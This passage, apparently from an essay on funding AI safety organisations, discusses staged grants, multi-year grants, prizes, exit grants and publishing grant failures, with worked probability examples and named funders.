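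Early results are worth using even if they are a poor guide to quality. If a year's results identified the best ten projects perfectly, the second plan would do 4.3 times as much good as the first. If the correlation between early results and the logarithm of a project's true value were 0.5, the second plan would do about 2.4 times as much good, and at a correlation of 0.2, about 1.4 times.

These gains assume that a project which did well with $50,000 will do equally well per dollar with another $500,000. That may be false if the team cannot grow or if its first success was luck. Large renewals are justified if some projects are consistently better than others, but if early results are mostly luck, it would make more sense to fund more first grants. The best test is to compare grantees again in their second year and see whether those who did well in their first still do better than the others.

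Coefficient's Project Tailwind funds new organisations in stages, with $200,000 to $2 million at the earliest stage, $2 million to $20 million at the next, and $20 million to more than $200 million to expand. BlueDot gives new projects $20,000 to $200,000 for 6 to 12 months and can introduce them to larger funders. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the fund plans to be fast and "tolerant of failure" because it expects a lot of money to arrive before there are enough organisations to use it.

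The danger for grantees is running out of money between one stage of funding and the next. A founder with a six-month grant has to start raising money again after two or three months, before there is much to report. A funder can reduce this problem by deciding on renewals at least six months before the money runs out, which means most first grants should last a year or more.

### Multi-year grants and staged payments

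Multi-year grants give an organisation time to hire good people, who may not leave a secure job for a one-year contract. Coefficient's grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, for example, covers two years. But longer grants may protect a group from losing a funder less than they seem to. If a funder has a 20 per cent chance of declining at each renewal, a group on yearly grants faces five renewals in six years and a 67 per cent chance of losing the funder, while a group on three-year grants faces one renewal and a 20 per cent chance. However, a funder's reasons for leaving can build up between renewals. If it has a 20 per cent chance of losing interest each year, the chance that it declines after three years is 49 per cent. The longer grant then mostly postpones the loss, and gives the group more warning if the funder is open about its change of mind.

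Multi-year grants also stop the funder from moving money when something better turns up. Staged payments are a compromise, in which the funder approves the whole amount but releases later parts only if the grantee meets stated conditions. The conditions should not depend on a particular research result. If a group must show that its method for detecting deceptive models works before its second payment, it has a reason to hide a negative finding. A better condition would be to complete the tests and publish them, whatever the results. Part of Coefficient's grant to Resolution depends on hiring and computing needs, which ties the money to how much the group can use.

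A funder can avoid predicting results by paying for research after it is finished. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on making AI systems accept correction, has paid $75,000 in prizes for work that already existed. Its evaluators could read the finished research instead of guessing from a proposal. But researchers have to support themselves until a prize arrives, so prizes mainly help people who have savings or another job. The fund also makes ordinary grants, and gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round.

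### Leaving a grantee well

A funder that decides to leave can offer an exit grant, a final payment that gives the organisation time to find other money or close in an orderly way. In the runway example, six months of the main funder's support is $400,000. Together with the smaller reserve, this would keep the organisation running for 13 and a half months without cuts and lower its chance of closing from 43 to 29 per cent. The funder pays only if it leaves, so the expected cost is $80,000 a year, a tenth of the annual grant.

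Exit grants are most useful when a good organisation no longer fits the funder's strategy. The Long-Term Future Fund did something similar for its applicants when it closed, by keeping most of its remaining money for existing applications and other projects. Exit grants are a poor use of money when the project is harmful or its managers are dishonest, and a bankrupt funder cannot make them.

### Publishing the failures

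A funder that expects most of its grants to fail can explain away any run of failures, and outsiders cannot tell a bold strategy from bad judgement. Published results would help them do so. If each grant has a one in ten chance of being a hit, the chance of seeing none in the first 20 is 12 per cent, so that result should not cause alarm. The chance of none in the first 50 is about 0.5 per cent, so a funder with no hits by then should doubt its strategy. This test works only if the funder writes down what would count as a hit before it makes the grants.

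AI safety funders publish little about how their grants turned out. The Long-Term Future Fund's last narrative report on its grants covered those made up to March 2024, more than two years before the fund closed. Its successor has promised quarterly reports, but if these only list new grants, they won't show how the old ones turned out.

Funders have good reason to be cautious about reporting failures publicly. A small organisation could lose its next grant, even if it did competent work on an idea that turned out to be wrong, and grantees would be less candid with a funder that might publish what they said. A funder can publish the number of failures in each year's grants without naming anyone, and describe individual cases only with the grantee's consent. It can always be frank about its own mistakes, such as a reference it did not check or a warning it ignored. Other grantmakers can learn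 more from these mistakes than from a list of successes, because they are about to read similar proposals.
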